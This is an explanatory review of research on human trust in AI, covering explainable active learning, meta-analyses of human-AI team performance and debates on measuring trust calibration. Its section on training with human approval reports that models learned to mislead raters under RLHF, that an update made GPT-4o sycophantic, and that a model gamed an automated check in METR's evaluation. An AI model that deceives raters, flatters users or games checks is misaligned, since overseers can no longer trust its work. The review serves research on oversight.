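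*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations in active learning, in which the model selects the examples it is least certain about for a person to label, so that it needs fewer labels. The study compared three versions of the system. The first only requested labels, the second also showed the model's prediction, and the third showed the prediction and the reasons for it.

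Explanations helped people calibrate their trust and encouraged them to give richer feedback than a label. They also increased mental workload and anchored people to the model's judgment. Anchoring is more serious in teaching than in taking advice because a teacher who accepts a wrong prediction adds it to the training data, where it can reinforce the model's error. People's responses to explanations also depended on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoyed thinking hard.

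Active learning makes it hard for even an attentive teacher to judge a model's progress. As the model improves, it selects increasingly difficult cases for the teacher to label, and Ghai and colleagues found that people struggled to label these and to know when to stop. A teacher who judged the model only by the cases it selected could easily conclude that it was getting worse.

### Training language models on approval

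Developers also use human judgments to teach language models, on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The language model therefore also learns to produce whatever raters mistake for competence.

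Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that raters judge answers by fluency, confidence, length and surface plausibility when the subject is beyond their expertise. The paper is an argument, not an experiment, but its claim fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations made people more confident in answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

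The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and raters approve right answers with probability *r* and wrong ones with probability *w*. Its approval rate is

$$A = pr + (1-p)w$$

If a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 75%. Raising its accuracy by 10 points raises approval by 3 points. If its wrong answers instead become convincing enough that raters approve 80% of them, approval rises by 10 points with no gain in accuracy. After that, a 10-point gain in accuracy raises approval by only 1 point, because the reward for being right depends on *r* − *w*, the gap between raters' approval rates for right and wrong answers. Training on approval can thus weaken the signal for accuracy.

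Wen and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in practice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people limited time to judge answers to reading comprehension questions and programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. The models were small by today's standards, and raters with more time might have caught more errors.

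In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively agreeable. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the signal that had been limiting flattery. Users in trials had liked the new version, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The incident concerned agreeableness more than accuracy, but it shows that many users can approve of a change that makes a model worse.

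Raters need evidence about an answer beyond how persuasive it is. For a program, this could be the results of tests that the model did not write, and for a factual claim, the relevant passage of a source. Kazeev and Phan want developers to judge advice by outcomes chosen in advance, such as clinical results, though these may take years to arrive. Raters would also need to see how the model answers the same question when the user expresses the opposite opinion, since they cannot tell from a single answer whether the model is just agreeing with the user. And they need the option to say they can't tell which answer is better, because a forced guess rewards whichever one looks better.

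Another model can help raters find errors. In 2024, OpenAI reported that people who reviewed code with help from a model trained to criticise it did better than unaided reviewers 60% of the time, although the critic sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Where a computer can check the answer, developers can use that check instead of the rater's impression, but a model can exploit the check too, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. A rater who saw only that such a solution had passed would approve it, so she would also need to see how the model produced it.

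## Reviews and meta-analyses

Individual experiments on transparency have found benefits, harms and no effect, often with too few participants to distinguish a small effect from none. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and can detect effects that a single experiment misses. The largest meta-analyses in this field measure how well people perform with an AI's help, not how accurate their beliefs about the AI are, so they provide only indirect evidence about transparency.

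### Performance with and without AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

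| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative AI only |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the first comparison | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

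In both analyses, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Cabrera, Perer and Hong saw both patterns with AIs that were right 73% of the time. People who spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone reached 69% with help, still below the AI, while people who identified 81% of birds alone reached 90%.

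Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, knowing the subject may help users judge answers more than information about the system does. They did not test this, and part of the split in results would occur anyway, because people who override a much better adviser usually get a worse result.

The 2024 analysis also found that neither explanations nor confidence displays made a statistically significant difference to the results. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without, and by 0.59 with confidence displays and 0.66 without. They fell short of the better of the human or AI alone by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, and by 0.12 with confidence displays and 0.29 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might give explanations and confidence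 less attention.

That advice goes further than the evidence. The intervals are consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm, and the experiments with explanations differed in many other ways from those without them. An average can also hide two real effects that cancel out. In two of the three tasks that Bansal and colleagues studied, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

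In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone (p = 0.002). People may have used the explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones, or the explanations may simply have made them agree more often with an AI that was better than they were. A comparison with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone would help separate these possibilities, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no link with explanations in that comparison, and only 54 experiments provided the data. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests and describe these results as exploratory.

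The 2026 estimates also depend on how accurately AI agents read 420 papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people working alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

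### Reviews of trust and transparency

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. They described the results but did not calculate an average effect. They excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because these cannot show whether a rise in trust was deserved. This left only two papers on medicine, a field where many researchers had simply tried to increase trust.

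Even without help, people usually trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones. But in some studies they trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little. They also overreacted when reliability dropped, judging a system that fell from 100% to 80% reliability as less reliable than one that had stayed at 80%.

Attempts to help users rely on systems appropriately had mixed results, and Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that transparency is no panacea. Confidence levels and updated reliability figures often helped, although some displays increased workload. Explanations helped in some studies and made no difference in others. Okamura and Yamada found that warnings shown only when someone relied on the system too much or too little worked better than a constant display of its performance. When Rechkemmer and colleagues gave participants false reliability figures, the participants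 soon disregarded them and judged the system by what they saw. This suggests that users can correct for false claims, but only if they can find out when the system is wrong.

Reviews from human factors, the field that studies operators of aircraft, plants and vehicles, are more positive. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites several that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without added time or workload. However, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. A meta-analysis of ten studies could easily miss a modest benefit, so this result does not contradict the reviews, but it leaves their positive conclusions with little statistical support.

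### Operators and online participants

Differences in participants may not fully explain why human factors research has more positive findings than research on AI advice. Studies of AI advice use people recruited online, but many of the "trained operators" in human factors studies are students. Of the 61 laboratory studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, 29 explicitly recruited students and only eight recruited experts. Studies of professionals are often small. For example, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship's navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*.

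*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* is a good example of how these experiments work. In it, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, participants saw only how the adviser weighed travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, they also saw which conditions it had considered, such as rain, and how it expected those conditions to affect each vehicle. With the fuller display, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

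Some participants also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this had no overall benefit. When the adviser was less confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice.

The best-supported explanation for the difference between the two fields is probably what the system discloses. The students could compare the adviser's reasoning with a map and figures on the same screen, whereas a list of influential words in a review offers no such check. The maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this directly and found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easier. None of the studies described here gave operators and online participants the same disclosures to see whether the difference disappears.

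Some evidence supports training. Wischnewski and colleagues cite Johnson and colleagues, who found that a training phase helped people calibrate their trust. They also cite Leichtmann and colleagues, who found that teaching people how a system worked helped less than showing them explanations. Neither study shows that trained people gain more from transparency than untrained people do. Pooled evidence on expertise is also inconclusive, and it concerns AI help in general rather than transparency. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same shortfall of 0.23 for experts and non-experts, while the 2026 one found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants.

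Repeated use could matter because people have far more chance to learn over 200 missions than over the 15 cases in the skin-lesion study. Trust develops with experience, but this doesn't show that transparency becomes more useful with practice. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies, so we can't tell from their review what happens after months on the job.

The evidence on stakes is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that more serious consequences made people see a system as less trustworthy, while Yin and colleagues found no effect of stakes on trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that larger rewards reduced overreliance. But higher stakes can hardly explain the vehicle results, because the students risked only part of a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars.

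The advantage of human factors displays is also less certain than the vehicle experiment suggests. In two earlier experiments with similar tasks, transparency made people more inclined to agree with the adviser, and most of the benefit came from people accepting correct advice. In another experiment, people given more transparency were worse at rejecting incorrect advice.

### Different measures, different verdicts

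These literatures are hard to compare because researchers use "calibration" for several different measurements. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux write that trust is hard to study partly because there is a lack of standard protocols. Wischnewski and colleagues found three main methods of measuring calibration. The most common is to check whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Another is to correlate trust with reliability, and the third is to compare people's reliance with the best possible reliance.

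An invented example shows how much these can differ. A user working alone gets a task right 80% of the time. She uses three systems equally often, wants only to get as many answers right as possible, and relies on any system she thinks is more accurate than she is.

| System's accuracy | Her trust (1–7) | Accuracy she believes it has | Does she rely on it? | Should she? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.0 | 85% | Yes | No |
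| 75% | 5.5 | 90% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 6.0 | 95% | Yes | Yes |

She is well calibrated by the first method because she trusts better systems more, and perfectly calibrated by the second because the correlation between her trust and the systems' accuracy is 1. Yet she overestimates the systems' accuracy by 15 percentage points on average and relies on two that are less accurate than she is. She gets 75% of her answers right, but could get about 83% by using only the best system and otherwise working alone.

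We can't tell from the trust scores whether users trust a system too much, because a rating of 5.0 out of 7 and an accuracy of 60% are on different scales. Reliance can also be a misleading measure of what users believe about accuracy, because a user who knew exactly how accurate all three systems were might still use every one to save time.

Scharowski and Perrig (2024) tested two questionnaires with 1,485 people who observed trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found evidence that trust and distrust are distinct and can coexist. A warning might therefore make users more suspicious without lowering their trust scores, and a study that measured only trust would miss that effect. Ventura and colleagues recommend asking about individual answers instead, though their own participants could hardly distinguish trust from accuracy.

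### Whether trust is the right thing to measure

Benk and Sokol argue that better measurement would not solve the problem, because trust calibration suits only problems whose possible situations, options and outcomes are known. Decision theorists call these small-world problems. In a large-world problem, some situations, options or outcomes are unknown, and the person may not yet know what she wants.

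Benk and Sokol divide decisions into three levels: which option to choose, how to go about choosing, and what the goals and options are. Taking an AI's advice is a form of delegation, which is one way to go about choosing, along with following a rule or proceeding in small steps. A researcher who asks only whether someone trusted the advice appropriately treats the other levels as already settled. Benk and Sokol think many studies turn open problems into closed ones in this way to make them measurable. They would prefer people and AI systems to work out together what is uncertain, including whether to delegate at all.

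A strong reply is that researchers need more formal rigour. Guo and colleagues define good reliance by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows what each outcome is worth. Hullman and colleagues argue that without such a framework, an experiment can describe what people do but cannot show that they decided badly. The invented example supports them, since we can call the user's reliance a mistake only because her goal and her own accuracy were specified. Benk and Sokol answer that such a framework works only once the decision problem is settled, and they question the assumption that it is.

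Decisions with no single right answer usually include some questions that have one. The hiker in Benk and Sokol's example may not know whether she values speed or safety more, but she still benefits from knowing how often the tool measures a path correctly. Their argument is a good reason not to judge the whole decision by her trust in the tool, but a weaker reason to stop measuring whether her beliefs about the tool are accurate. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

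Their criticism also applies to the meta-analyses, which could include only experiments that scored performance. In the 2024 analysis, 336 of the 370 results came from tasks in which people chose between options or gave a number. People often ask chatbots for advice that nobody could score this way.

### Whether older results apply to current assistants

The 2024 and 2026 analyses both found that AI tends to help people, but that people with AI tend to do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that this pattern has held despite a change in technology. The evidence about explanations is less consistent, as the first analysis found no significant effect and the second found a positive association. Older results about explanations are therefore a poor guide to how a reasoning trace affects someone using a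 current chatbot.

Even the generative AI results lag behind current products, because Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, and a model is often out of date by the time an experiment using it passes review. Another limitation of the 2024 analysis is that 65 of its results came from "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which researchers simulate the AI. These can show how people respond to advice, but not what kinds of mistakes a real system makes.

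Improvements in AI can also change the pooled results without any change in users' judgment. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time and overrides one in ten of an AI's answers at random. Compared with always accepting the AI's answers, this lowers her accuracy by 1 percentage point if the AI is right 70% of the time, and by 3.5 points if it is right 95% of the time. She is equally bad at spotting errors in both cases, but a meta-analysis would show a larger shortfall with the better AI.

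The averages also cover very different experiments. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation in people's gains from AI reflected real differences between results rather than chance. A developer deciding whether to show explanations in a medical chatbot could learn little from the average and would have to test that chatbot with the people who use it.
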